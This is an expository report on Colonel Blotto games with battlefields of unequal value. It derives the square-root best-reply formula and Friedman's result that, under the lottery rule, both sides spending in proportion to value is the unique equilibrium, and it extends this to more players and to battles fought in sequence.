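# Colonel Blotto games with battlefields of unequal value: Friedman's equilibrium and when spending is proportional to value

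## The game, its rules and the example used throughout

A Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model of a contest on several fronts. Each player has a fixed budget of some resource, such as troops, money or staff time, and splits it among a number of targets, called battlefields. The players choose their splits at the same time. The amounts committed to each battlefield determine who wins it, or how likely each player is to win it. In the weighted version, the battlefields have different values, so each player must decide how much to commit to valuable ones, which the opponent will probably contest heavily, and how much to less valuable ones, which the opponent may barely contest.

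The French mathematician Émile Borel posed a problem of this kind in 1921, in one of the earliest papers on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Kjeldsen (2001) recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that Borel asked whether a player has a best "method of play", and already considered choosing the method at random. Few people knew of the paper until an English translation came out in 1953.

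Colonel Blotto himself has a separate origin. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, trace the name to a puzzle by Hubert Phillips in *The Week-End Problems Book* of 1933, in which Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses. But Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the colonel's first appearance to 1924. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, had Blotto and an enemy fight over "hills of different values", a military version of the weighted game.

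Later papers applied the game to civilian problems. Writing from the confectioner M & M's Candies, Friedman (1958) studied how to divide an advertising budget among areas and media in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, and found a case in which both sides should spend in proportion to value. In *Blotto Politics* (Washburn, 2013), the battlefields are American states with unequal numbers of electoral votes, and two political parties hold the budgets.

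### Notation and the running example

Player A has a budget X and player B a budget Y. Battlefield i has value v_i, and the values add up to V. A spends x_i on battlefield i and B spends y_i. No amount may be negative, and neither player's total may exceed their budget. The players can divide their budgets as finely as they like, and both know all the values and both budgets. A player's payoff is the expected value won, which is the sum of each battlefield's value times the player's chance of winning it.

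The running example has three battlefields, worth 5, 3 and 2, for a total value of V = 10. A has 60 units to spend and B has 40. The proportional allocation puts the share v_i/V of a player's budget on battlefield i, which gives (30, 18, 12) for A and (20, 12, 8) for B.

### Two winning rules

Under the highest-allocation rule, the player who spends more on a battlefield wins it for certain. Authors treat ties differently; in this report, each side gets half the battlefield's value. Under the lottery rule, a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of the total spending there, x_i/(x_i + y_i) for A. If neither side spends anything on a battlefield, each has an even chance.

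In their survey *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) call these the auction and the lottery "contest success functions", as does much of the literature. They associate the auction form with contests in which chance plays little part, and the lottery form with contests in which much still depends on chance after both sides have spent.

The same allocations can give different results under the two rules. If both players in the running example spend on each battlefield in proportion to its value, A has 60 percent of the spending on every battlefield. Under the lottery rule, A's expected payoff is then 6 and B's is 4, while under the highest-allocation rule A wins all 10.

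### Best replies and equilibrium

A best reply is an allocation that earns a player the most against a given allocation of the opponent. Suppose A spends (30, 18, 12) under the highest-allocation rule. B can win 5 by spending a little over 30 units, either on the first battlefield or on the other two together. Winning any set worth more than 5 would take over 42 units, which exceeds B's budget. So 5 is the most B can get, and (31, 5, 4) is one of many best replies.

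In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The two proportional allocations are not an equilibrium under the highest-allocation rule, because B can raise its payoff from 0 to 5. The table shows the allocations that arise when the players take turns improving their payoffs under that rule, and what the same allocations would earn under the lottery rule.

| Move | A's allocation | B's allocation | Highest-allocation payoffs (A, B) | Lottery payoffs (A, B) |
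|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 18, 12 | 20, 12, 8 | 10, 0 | 6.00, 4.00 |
| B changes | 30, 18, 12 | 31, 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 6.31, 3.69 |
| A changes | 40, 12, 8 | 31, 5, 4 | 10, 0 | 6.27, 3.73 |
| B changes | 40, 12, 8 | 0, 20, 20 | 5, 5 | 6.70, 3.30 |

Under the highest-allocation rule, no pair of definite allocations is an equilibrium, because one side can always gain by changing its allocation. If A knows how B has divided its 40 units, A can spend slightly more on every battlefield, win the full value of 10 and still have nearly 20 units left. B would therefore have to win nothing in an equilibrium. But if B knows A's allocation, B can always win something, since A would need 40 units on each of the three battlefields, 120 in all, to prevent it. The argument does not depend on the values 5, 3 and 2. It holds whenever the richer side has more than the poorer side's budget but less than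 n times as much, where n is the number of battlefields. With n times as much or more, the richer side can match the poorer side's whole budget on every battlefield.

Kovenock and Roberson report that when all battlefields have the same value, equal budgets do not restore a stable pair of allocations either, except in the trivial case of two battlefields, where every split earns the same. When the values differ, equal budgets sometimes do. Gross and Wagner found that with three battlefields and equal forces, Blotto should send everything to the most valuable one if the three values cannot form the sides of a proper triangle. The values 5, 3 and 2 just meet this condition because 3 + 2 = 5, so an opponent who gives up the first battlefield to take the other two gains exactly as much as it loses. The instability in the running example therefore comes from the unequal budgets of 60 and 40.

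### Pure strategies, mixed strategies and constant sums

A definite allocation such as (31, 5, 4) is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy draws the allocation at random from a chosen distribution, so the opponent may know the odds but not the outcome. Under the highest-allocation rule, B wins nothing with any definite allocation that A can predict, but B can do better by randomizing. Suppose B tosses a fair coin and plays (40, 0, 0) on heads and (0, 20, 20) on tails. If A spends more than 40 on the first battlefield, less than 20 is left for the other two, and B wins both on tails. If A spends less than 40 there, B wins the first battlefield on heads. Either way B collects 5 at least half the time. An exact tie at 40 doesn't help A either, so B averages at least 2.5. This coin toss is only an illustration and need not be B's best mixture. Finding the best one is much harder, although an equilibrium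 in mixed strategies always exists under this rule.

Each pair of payoffs in the table adds up to 10, so this is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Gross and Wagner score the game so that the payoffs sum to zero, with Blotto gaining the value of each hill he wins and losing the value of each hill the enemy takes. A player who expects 6 of the 10 points, and so concedes 4, scores 2 on their scale.

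Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game. An equilibrium strategy also secures at least this payoff whatever the opponent does. So if two proposed solutions of the same game give player A different payoffs, at least one of them is wrong.

### Why the lottery rule is easier to solve

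Under the lottery rule, every change in the table lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. B's first change, for example, lowers B's payoff from 4 to 3.69. A few examples do not establish an equilibrium, but the reason for these losses is general, since each additional unit a player puts on a battlefield adds less than the one before. If A has 30 units on the battlefield worth 5, B's first 10 units there add an expected 1.25, the next 10 add 0.75, the next 10 add 0.50 and the next 10 add only 0.36. Under the highest-allocation rule, B's first 29 units would add nothing, and going from 29 to 31 would add the whole 5.

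Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the return on one more unit in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game*. In the present notation, B's payoff from battlefield i rises at the rate v_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)². This rate falls as y_i grows, so the payoff is concave, meaning that each extra unit adds less than the one before. A player therefore does best by spreading the budget until the last unit earns the same on every battlefield in use. Concavity also generally gives the game an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the players do not need to randomise.

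The payoffs are smooth except at one point. If A puts nothing on a battlefield, B wins all of it with any amount above zero. A proof that relies on smooth payoffs therefore needs a separate argument for allocations that leave a battlefield empty.

### Questions to settle first

Published solutions to Blotto games often differ because they solve different games. Five questions identify which game is at hand.

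1. Which winning rule applies? The practical test is whether a side that spends slightly less still has a real chance of winning. Intermediate cases exist: in the odds x^r/(x^r + y^r), the return exponent r sets how sharply outspending pays. A side with 30 units against 20 wins 60 percent of the time at r = 1, which is the lottery rule, and 69 percent at r = 2.

2. Do both sides value the battlefields alike? Liu and colleagues call a game heterogeneous if the values differ between battlefields but not between players, and generalized if they also differ between players. Generalized games are usually not constant-sum. If B valued the three battlefields at 2, 3 and 5 while A kept to 5, 3 and 2, then A winning the first two and B the third would give them 8 and 5, a total of 13, whereas A winning everything would give only 10.

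3. Is the aim total value or a majority? A sure 6 points and a 60 percent chance of all 10 are equally good for a player who counts expected value. For a player who needs more than half the points, as a presidential candidate does, the sure 6 always succeeds and the gamble fails four times in ten.

4. Does unspent budget have any value? The standard game assumes that it has none, so players may as well spend everything. Campaign money left over after election day comes close to that; a firm's advertising money does not. If each unit kept back were worth 1 elsewhere, each side in the running example would spend only 2.5 units of its own budget under the lottery rule, a quarter of V, by a theorem that Kovenock and Roberson state.

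5. How many players are there? The lottery rule extends easily, since each player's chance is still a share of the total spending. A third player who put 20 units on the first battlefield, against A's 30 and B's 20, would cut A's chance there from 60 to 43 percent. The minimax guarantee does not extend, because it covers only two-player games.

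## How to reply to a known allocation: the square-root formula

Suppose A knows how B will divide its budget, or can predict it well enough to act on. A then has to split X units across the battlefields to earn the most against the amount y_i that B spends on each battlefield i. Under the lottery rule, the best split is given by a short formula, which Friedman proposed in the 1958 paper on advertising. Chowdhury, Kovenock and colleagues (2021) point out in *Focality and Asymmetry in Multi-battle Contests* that this formula is correct only if the best reply spends something on every battlefield, so a complete answer also needs a rule for which battlefields A should abandon.

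### Deriving the formula

Assume for now that B spends something on every battlefield. The formula for the return on one more unit, with the players' roles swapped, then says that A's payoff from battlefield i rises at the rate

v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)²

per unit. A best reply brings this rate to the same level on every battlefield that A uses. Call this common rate λ. Setting the expression above equal to λ and solving for the total spending on the battlefield gives

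x_i + y_i = √(v_i y_i)/√λ.

The two sides' combined spending on each battlefield is therefore proportional to √(v_i y_i). Over all battlefields it must add up to the two budgets, X + Y. Write S for the sum of √(v_j y_j) over all battlefields. Then √λ = S/(X + Y), and A's best reply is

x_i = (X + Y) √(v_i y_i)/S − y_i.

A works out how the combined budgets should be divided across the battlefields, then spends on each one its share minus what B has already put there. Because the payoff is concave, equal marginal returns across battlefields are enough to guarantee a best reply, and that reply is unique.

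The formula has a square root because A's rate of gain on a battlefield falls with the square of the total spent there. A's next unit can only win the part of the value that B still holds, which is B's share y_i/(x_i + y_i). The unit also counts for less when more has already been spent, by a factor of 1/(x_i + y_i). With y_i fixed, doubling the total therefore cuts the rate to a quarter, so a battlefield with four times the product v_i y_i needs only twice the total spending to bring its rate down to the common level.

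The same algebra gives A's payoff directly. B keeps v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i) from battlefield i, and these amounts add up to S²/(X + Y), so A earns the rest, V − S²/(X + Y).

The formula uses only the replying player's values, so it still holds if the opponent values the battlefields differently. It also covers several opponents. Feldman, Lai and Zhang derived it in *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* for computer users who divide a fixed budget among bids on many machines and receive a share of each machine equal to their share of the bids on it. Each user needs to know only the total that everyone else has bid on each machine, which replaces y_i in the formula.

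### A reply that uses every battlefield

In the running example, with values 5, 3 and 2, suppose B spends (10, 10, 20), far too much on the least valuable battlefield. A has 60 units, so the two budgets total 100. The last two columns of the table show A's gain per additional unit under the best reply and under the proportional split (30, 18, 12).

| Value | B's spending | √(v_i y_i) | Combined spending | A's best reply | Rate at best reply | Rate at proportional split |
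|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7.07 | 37.47 | 27.47 | 0.0356 | 0.0313 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.48 | 29.02 | 19.02 | 0.0356 | 0.0383 |
| 2 | 20 | 6.32 | 33.51 | 13.51 | 0.0356 | 0.0391 |
| Sum | 40 | 18.87 | 100.00 | 60.00 | | |

The equal rates in the sixth column confirm that the reply is optimal. A earns 10 − 356.2/100, or about 6.438. The proportional split earns 6.429, and its rates are unequal because it puts slightly too much on the first battlefield and too little on the other two.

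A's best reply on one battlefield depends on B's allocations to all the others, because they determine how much a unit could add to A's payoff elsewhere. Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with two players who have 200 units each and four battlefields worth 15 apiece. The opponent puts some amount on one battlefield and splits the remainder equally over the other three. If that amount is 50, the best reply there is also 50. As the opponent raises it, the best reply falls slowly to a low of about 45.7, when the opponent spends 118, and then rises again. As the opponent's amount nears 200, so does the best reply, because the opponent has so little on the other three battlefields that small amounts win them almost surely and the rest of the budget can go to the first.

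The best reply therefore changes little when the opponent's allocation is near an even split. If the opponent puts 70 units on a battlefield instead of 50, the best reply is to put about 49 there. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that a player who expects a rival to spend too much or too little on a battlefield should spend slightly less on it than in equilibrium. Matching the rival's excess is a mistake unless the excess is extreme.

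### When the formula turns negative

Now let B spend (2, 2, 36), and give A only 10 units. The combined budgets are 50, S is 14.10, and the formula gives (9.2, 6.7, −5.9). A can't spend a negative amount on the third battlefield, and replacing −5.9 with zero would raise A's total spending to 15.9 units, which exceeds the budget of 10.

The repair is to drop the battlefield and calculate again without it. To see which battlefields to drop, consider the rate at which the very first unit on a battlefield earns. With x_i = 0, the rate v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² becomes v_i/y_i, the battlefield's value divided by B's spending on it. A should enter a battlefield only if this first-unit rate exceeds λ, the rate that A's money earns elsewhere. So the procedure is:

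1. Rank the battlefields by v_i/y_i, from highest to lowest.
2. Apply the formula to all of them. If no amount is negative, this is the best reply.
3. Otherwise drop the lowest-ranked battlefield, removing its term from S and B's spending there from the combined budgets. Apply the formula to those that remain, and repeat until no amount is negative.

In the example the first-unit rates are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.056, so A drops the third battlefield. B has 4 units on the other two, so combined spending there is 14, and S falls to 3.16 + 2.45 = 5.61. Total spending should be 14 × 3.16/5.61 = 7.89 units on the first battlefield and 6.11 on the second. Subtracting B's 2 units on each gives A's reply, about (5.9, 4.1, 0). The common rate on the first two is 0.161, well above the 0.056 that a first unit would earn on the third, so A should stay out of it. A earns about 5.75, more than half the total value,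 with a quarter of B's budget. The proportional split (5, 3, 2) would earn 5.48.

If the formula gives several negative amounts at once, A can drop all those battlefields together. A negative amount on one battlefield lets the others add up to more than A's budget, so dropping that battlefield can only shrink the other amounts. This may turn a small positive amount negative, so A has to check again after every round.

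Kovenock and Arjona (2019), in *A full characterization of best-response functions in the lottery Colonel Blotto game*, solved the general case for any opponent who spends something on every battlefield. As Liu and colleagues restate the result, A goes down the ranking and adds battlefield k as long as v_k/y_k is greater than the common rate that A would reach by using only the first k battlefields. A then applies the square-root formula to the battlefields added. In the example, A adds the first battlefield (2.5 against 0.069) and the second (1.5 against 0.161) but not the third (0.056 against 0.079).

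Kovenock and Arjona proved the result by checking the formula against the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. Here the conditions require equal rates on all battlefields in use and no higher first-unit rate on any battlefield left out. Feldman and colleagues had already found the same procedure for their computer users, and noted that only the sorting step takes much computation. Sorting time grows only slightly faster than the number of battlefields, so the best reply is easy to compute even with thousands of them.

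Liu and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading, in which A pours out the budget like water. A spends first on the battlefield with the highest rate. As spending there rises, its rate falls until it equals that of the next battlefield, and A then spends on both, keeping their rates equal. A adds a third battlefield when the common rate has fallen to that battlefield's rate, and so on until the budget runs out.

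Against (2, 2, 36), A puts its first 0.58 units on the first battlefield, which lowers the rate there from 2.5 to 1.5. After that, 56 percent of each further unit goes to the first battlefield and 44 percent to the second. The third becomes worth entering only once A has spent 19.8 units, when the common rate has fallen to 0.056. A would therefore leave the third battlefield empty with 10 units and contest all three with 25.

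This reading also shows how many units B needs to keep A off a battlefield. With B's other spending unchanged, about 12.5 units on the third battlefield, instead of 36, would be enough to lower A's first-unit rate there to 0.161, and A would stay away. Liu and colleagues use this threshold to work out what a player who moves first should commit.

### When the opponent leaves a battlefield empty

All of this assumes that B spends something on every battlefield. If B leaves one empty, the lottery rule gives all of it to A for any positive amount, however small, so A has no best reply.

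Suppose B allocates (25, 15, 0) and A has 60 units. If A puts 1 unit on the third battlefield and divides the other 59 in the best way, A earns 6.768. With 0.1 units on the third battlefield, A earns 6.797. The payoff rises towards 6.8 as this amount shrinks, because A can use the saved units on the other two battlefields. But if A puts nothing on the third battlefield, the two sides tie there, A expects only half its value, and the payoff drops to 5.8. A therefore has no best reply, because any positive amount can be improved on by a smaller one, and zero does worse than these small amounts.

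When the opponent spends nothing on battlefield i (y_i = 0), the square-root formula also allocates zero to it. Under the even tie rule, this wins only half the battlefield's value, even though a tiny amount of budget would win all of it. The formula produces no error in this case, so code that uses it needs to check for empty battlefields first.

One solution is to change the tie rule. Liu and colleagues award a battlefield that both sides leave empty to the player who replies, reasoning that this player could have taken it with an arbitrarily small amount. A's best reply to (25, 15, 0) is then (37.5, 22.5, 0), which earns the full 6.8. Another solution is to recognise that real budgets come in indivisible units, so there is a smallest possible bid and a best reply exists. In *Tycoon*, Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues describe a market for computer time with the same sharing rule, and observe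 that a user alone on a machine does best with the smallest possible bid.

With divisible budgets and the even tie rule, there is no best reply to an allocation that leaves a battlefield empty, so no equilibrium can contain such an allocation. This rules out the one point where the payoffs are not smooth. A search for pure-strategy equilibria can therefore consider only allocations that put something on every battlefield, and the formula applies to those without corrections.

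Feldman and colleagues show that an equilibrium can fail to exist for the same reason when the players value the battlefields differently. In their example, one player values only the first of two machines and the other values both. The first player never bids on the second machine, so the other wants to bid as small a positive amount as possible there, but there is no smallest positive bid.

### Exploiting an opponent

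Knowing B's allocation never hurts A. A can at least copy B's proportions, scaled to its own budget, which gives A the same share of spending on every battlefield. Against (10, 10, 20), A could play (15, 15, 30) and earn exactly 6 of the 10 points. Feldman and colleagues use this copying argument to set a lower bound on what any bidder can get, as do Liu and colleagues.

How much more A earns with the best reply than with the proportional split depends on how badly B has misallocated. Against (10, 10, 20), A earned only 0.01 more, since A gets most of the benefit of B's mistake without adjusting. Against (2, 2, 36), A earned 0.27 more, about 5 percent.

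The proportional split is the equilibrium strategy in this game, so it secures A's equilibrium payoff whatever B does. A tailored reply can earn less if the prediction is wrong. Suppose A plays (27.47, 19.02, 13.51), expecting (10, 10, 20), but B has anticipated this and makes its best reply. A then earns 5.99, slightly less than the 6 that the proportional split secures. The loss can be larger when A has 10 units against B's 40. If A abandons the third battlefield and B foresees it, B can take that battlefield with almost no units and put nearly all 40 into the other two. A then earns about 1.6, compared with 2 from the proportional split. A tailored reply that gains 0.27 if the prediction is right can therefore lose 0.40 if B foresees it, so A should abandon battlefields only on good evidence about B's allocation.

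### Testing a claimed equilibrium

Two allocations that each put something on every battlefield form an equilibrium exactly when each is the square-root reply to the other. The quickest way to check a claimed equilibrium is to compute the rates v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² for A and v_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)² for B, using each player's own values if the players' values differ. Each player's rates must be equal across the battlefields.

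Suppose A plays (27.47, 19.02, 13.51) and B plays (10, 10, 20). A's rates are all 0.0356, so A passes the test. B's rates are 0.098, 0.068 and 0.024, so B fails, and its next unit would earn about four times as much on the first battlefield as on the third. Switching to the formula's reply, (20.42, 11.85, 7.73), raises B's payoff from 3.56 to 4.01. A numerical solution will rarely pass the test exactly, so the size of the possible gain matters. A gain of 0.0001 is probably due to rounding, whereas a gain of 0.45 means the solution is wrong.

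Repeating the replies can also find an equilibrium. A's best reply to B's new allocation is (30.11, 17.96, 11.93), which is already close to (30, 18, 12), A's half of the equilibrium that Friedman found. Under the highest-allocation rule, the same exchange of replies never settled. Feldman and colleagues simulated repeated best replies with 100 machines and between 5 and 250 users, each with different values for the machines, and the bids settled within about five rounds. They also tried a cruder method for users who cannot write down a formula for their payoff, in which each user repeatedly moves a small fixed sum from the machine with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. With fewer than 60 users, this method had not settled after 500 rounds. These simulations do not guarantee that repeated replies will settle in every game. If they do settle with something on every battlefield,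 each allocation is a best reply to the others, so the result is an equilibrium.

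## Friedman's equilibrium: both sides spend in proportion to value

As the players in the running example kept replying to each other, A's spending moved towards (30, 18, 12) and B's towards (20, 12, 8). Both allocations are proportional to the battlefields' values, and under the lottery rule, proportional spending by both players is the only equilibrium for any values and any two budgets.

### The advertising problem

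In his 1958 advertising paper, Friedman solved several models that make different assumptions about how advertising affects sales. In the model behind the proportional result, two firms compete in several markets. Each market has a fixed sales potential, which the firms share in the ratio of their advertising there, and each firm divides a fixed budget among the markets to maximize its total sales. Uchiyama (内山, 1966), in *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分*, a Japanese note on dividing advertising money, reports Friedman's answer that each firm's spending in a market is proportional to that market's potential. According to Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, Friedman used the theory of strictly competitive games, a class that includes constant-sum games.

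In this model, a firm with 60 percent of the advertising in a market gets 60 percent of the sales, whereas in a Blotto game a player with 60 percent of the spending on a battlefield has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it. The average payoffs are the same, so the equilibrium is too. The assumption that sales potential is fixed matters more than this difference, because it means that advertising only moves customers from one firm to the other. If advertising also brought in new customers, one firm's gain would no longer equal the other's loss, and the proofs below would not apply.

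The same game has several names. Marketing researchers call it "market share attraction", Robson calls such games "multi-item contests", and Duffy and Matros (2017), in *Stochastic Asymmetric Blotto Games*, call it the "total rule" version of the stochastic Blotto game. The economist Gordon Tullock popularised the share-of-spending rule in 1980, in work on rent-seeking (competition for favours such as monopoly licences), so many later papers call the rule the Tullock contest success function. Robson remarks that researchers on rent-seeking almost entirely ignored Friedman's paper and the marketing studies that followed it. Duffy and Matros credit Friedman with the first analytic solution, for two players who value the battlefields alike. Others later extended his solution to more players and to battles in sequence.

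### Proof from the marginal conditions

Suppose two allocations form an equilibrium and each puts something on every battlefield. Each player's next unit must then earn the same everywhere. Write λ_A and λ_B for the two players' common rates:

v_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² = λ_A and v_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)² = λ_B.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the value and the squared total, and leaves

y_i/x_i = λ_A/λ_B.

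The right-hand side is the same for every battlefield, so B's spending is a fixed multiple of A's. Since the two totals are Y and X, that multiple must be Y/X. Putting y_i = x_i Y/X back into A's condition gives

λ_A = (v_i/x_i) · XY/(X + Y)².

The only part that could differ between battlefields is v_i/x_i, so it must be constant, which makes A's spending proportional to value. The budgets then fix the amounts:

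x_i = X v_i/V and y_i = Y v_i/V.

Because each player's payoff is concave, equal rates are enough to make each allocation a best reply to the other.

The square-root formula confirms this. If B spends Y v_i/V, then √(v_i y_i) is proportional to v_i, so the formula divides the combined budgets in proportion to value. A's best reply is (X + Y)v_i/V − Y v_i/V, or X v_i/V. A's payoff, V − S²/(X + Y), becomes V X/(X + Y), because S² = VY. In the running example:

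| Value | A spends | B spends | A's chance | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

A earns 6 and B earns 4. With 61 units instead of 60, A would earn 6.04, and with 41 instead of 40, B would earn 4.06, so an extra unit is worth more to the poorer side.

The proof so far covers only allocations that spend something on every battlefield. That is enough because, as the previous section showed, an allocation that leaves a battlefield empty has no best reply, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium.

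Robson rules out empty battlefields by arguing instead that the return on the first unit spent there is unboundedly large. This holds for return exponents below 1, but under the lottery rule the first unit earns only v_i/y_i, which is why A's best reply to (2, 2, 36) left the third battlefield empty. Abandoning a battlefield can be the best reply to an opponent's mistake, but it can't happen in equilibrium, because the opponent would then cut its own spending there.

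### Proof by guarantee

A second proof shows how much the proportional allocation secures against any opponent. A puts X/V units on each point of value, which is 6 in the example. Let t_i = y_i/v_i be the amount B spends per point on battlefield i. A's chance of winning there is 6/(6 + t_i). B can choose a different t_i for each battlefield, but their value-weighted average cannot exceed Y/V, which is 4.

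As t rises, A's chance 6/(6 + t) falls more and more slowly. This makes it a convex function of t, so uneven spending hurts B. If B puts all 40 units on the first battlefield, which holds half the value, B spends 8 per point on that half and nothing on the other. A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.43 on the first half but rises from 0.6 to 1 on the second, so A's payoff rises from 6 to 7.14.

Jensen's inequality turns this into a general result. It states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. With a = X/V, A's payoff from the proportional allocation satisfies

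Σ v_i · a/(a + t_i) ≥ V · a/(a + Y/V) = V X/(X + Y).

Equality holds only if B spends its whole budget and spends the same amount per point of value, which is B's proportional allocation. The table shows the payoff from (30, 18, 12) against several allocations.

| B's allocation | B's spending per point | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |
| 13.3, 13.3, 13.3 | 2.7, 4.4, 6.7 | 6.13 |
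| 31, 5, 4 | 6.2, 1.7, 2 | 6.31 |
| 10, 10, 20 | 2, 3.3, 10 | 6.43 |
| 40, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 | 7.14 |
| 0, 20, 20 | 0, 6.7, 10 | 7.17 |

By the same argument, B's proportional allocation guarantees B at least V Y/(X + Y), or 4, whatever A does. The two guarantees add up to 10, the total value of the battlefields. So A cannot get more than 6 against (20, 12, 8), and B cannot get more than 4 against (30, 18, 12). Neither gains by switching, which makes the pair an equilibrium. The case where neither side spends on a battlefield needs no separate treatment here, because a player who spends proportionally spends something on every battlefield.

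### Why there is no other equilibrium

The guarantees also rule out every other equilibrium, including those in mixed strategies. In any other equilibrium of the running example, A would earn at least 6, since otherwise A would switch to (30, 18, 12), and B would earn at least 4 for the same reason. The payoffs add up to 10, so they would be exactly 6 and 4.

Now let A switch to (30, 18, 12) while B keeps its supposed equilibrium strategy. A cannot gain from the switch, so A earns at most 6. But (30, 18, 12) earns more than 6 against every allocation except (20, 12, 8). If B randomizes, A's payoff is an average over B's allocations, and it exceeds 6 unless B plays (20, 12, 8) with certainty. B must therefore play (20, 12, 8), and the same argument with the roles reversed shows that A must play (30, 18, 12).

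Any other equilibrium proposed for this game, such as one in which the weaker side concentrates its forces or randomises, therefore comes from a mistake or a changed rule. Duffy and Matros chose the lottery rule for a laboratory study partly because it gives a single prediction, whereas the highest-allocation rule typically has many equilibria.

### What the players need to know

A's equilibrium allocation, X v_i/V, does not depend on B's budget. A would spend (30, 18, 12) whether B had 10 units or 400, but would earn 8.57 in the first case and 1.30 in the second. Proportional spending is the best reply to an opponent who also spends proportionally, whatever that opponent's budget, so the equilibrium holds even if neither side knows how much the other has. Each side does need to know the relative values of the battlefields.

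How an analyst divides up the battlefields makes no difference either. If the battlefields worth 3 and 2 were merged into one worth 5, A would put 30 units on it, as much as it put on the two separately, and would still earn 6. A firm gets the same total for two towns whether it treats them as one market or two.

Robson shows that when one battlefield's value rises, both players move money to it from all the others, and both players' payoffs increase. If the third battlefield were worth 4 instead of 2, A would spend (25, 15, 20), which is a sixth less than before on each of the first two. A would earn 7.2 and B 4.8.

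Robson assumes that the outcomes on different battlefields are statistically independent, but if players care only about expected value, the equilibrium is the same without this assumption. If the three outcomes in the example are independent, A wins everything with probability 0.216 and nothing with probability 0.064. If a single random draw decides all three, A wins everything with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. A's expected payoff is 6 in both cases.

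Attitudes to risk can change how players divide their spending. Duffy and Matros suggest replacing each battlefield's value with the player's utility from winning it. If both players' utility is the square root of the value, the three battlefields count as 2.24, 1.73 and 1.41, and A spends about (24.9, 19.3, 15.8), which is more even than before. This adjustment treats the utility of each battlefield separately. The problem is harder if a player's utility depends on the total won, because the worth of one battlefield then depends on the results on the others.

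### Any number of players

Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, state that spending in proportion to value is the only equilibrium for any number of players, provided they all assign the same values to the battlefields. Each player's expected payoff is V times that player's share of all the budgets. If nobody spends on a battlefield, every player has an equal chance of winning it.

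Suppose a third player, C, joins the running example with 20 units and spends (10, 6, 4), while A and B spend what they spent before. The budgets now total 120, so A wins each battlefield with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. The payoffs are 5, 3.33 and 1.67. A and B each lose a sixth of their earlier payoff, and neither can recover any of it by reallocating its budget.

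Duffy and Matros omit the proof from the published paper, noting that it resembles Friedman's. The guarantee argument also proves the result, because under the lottery rule a player's chance depends on the others only through their combined spending. B and C are in effect one opponent with 60 units, so A's proportional allocation secures at least 5 even if they coordinate. B's secures at least 3.33 and C's at least 1.67, and these guarantees again add up to 10.

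In any equilibrium, each player must then earn exactly its guarantee. As in the two-player case, this is possible only if the other players' combined spending is proportional to value. With three players A, B and C, this means that B and C together spend in proportion to value, as do A and C, and A and B. Adding the three sums counts each player twice, so the total spending of all three is also proportional. Subtracting the combined spending of B and C leaves A's spending, which must be proportional too, and the same reasoning applies to B and to C. The argument covers mixed strategies and any number of players.

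Players therefore also gain nothing by merging or splitting up. If B and C pooled their 60 units, they would earn 5, the sum of what they earn separately.

### Battles fought one after another

In some contests, such as American presidential primaries, the battles come in sequence, and each side sees the result of one before it commits to the next. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2023) models this as a game with a fixed order of battlefields. In each battle, the players choose their amounts at the same time, then learn who won and how much each player spent. Each player tries to maximize the expected total value of the battlefields they win.

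Their solution is for each player to spend the remaining budget in proportion to the remaining values. With B_t for the budget left when battle t begins, the amount is

B_t · v_t/(v_t + v_{t+1} + … + v_m),

where m is the last battle. If the battles in the running example take place in the order 5, 3, 2, A spends half of its 60 units on the first, then three fifths of the remaining 30 on the second, and finally everything it has left. The amounts are 30, 18 and 12, as in the simultaneous game.

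Anbarci and colleagues prove that this rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that it remains a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players reach only through a mistake. They calculate the cost of breaking the rule once. Let a player have a units left against the rivals' combined b, and let k be the total remaining value divided by the value of the current battle. If the player spends Δ more than the rule prescribes and then returns to it, the loss is

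v_t · bΔ²k³ / [(a + b)((a + b)(k − 1) − Δk)(a + b + Δk)].

Δ is squared in the numerator, so a player loses by spending either too little or too much. Suppose A spends 36 on the first battle instead of 30. With a = 60, b = 40 and k = 2, the formula gives a loss of 0.058, and A's total falls to 5.94. Under the rule, A then divides its remaining 24 units into 14.4 and 9.6, against B's 12 and 8. A's chance of winning is about 0.55 in each of the last two battles.

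The simultaneous result carries over to battlefields contested in sequence because B, following the rule, spends 20, 12 and 8 whatever A spends and whoever wins. A therefore faces the same problem as if B had committed to these amounts in advance. Earlier victories don't affect later spending when each side is maximizing the total value it wins, but they would for a candidate who needs a majority.

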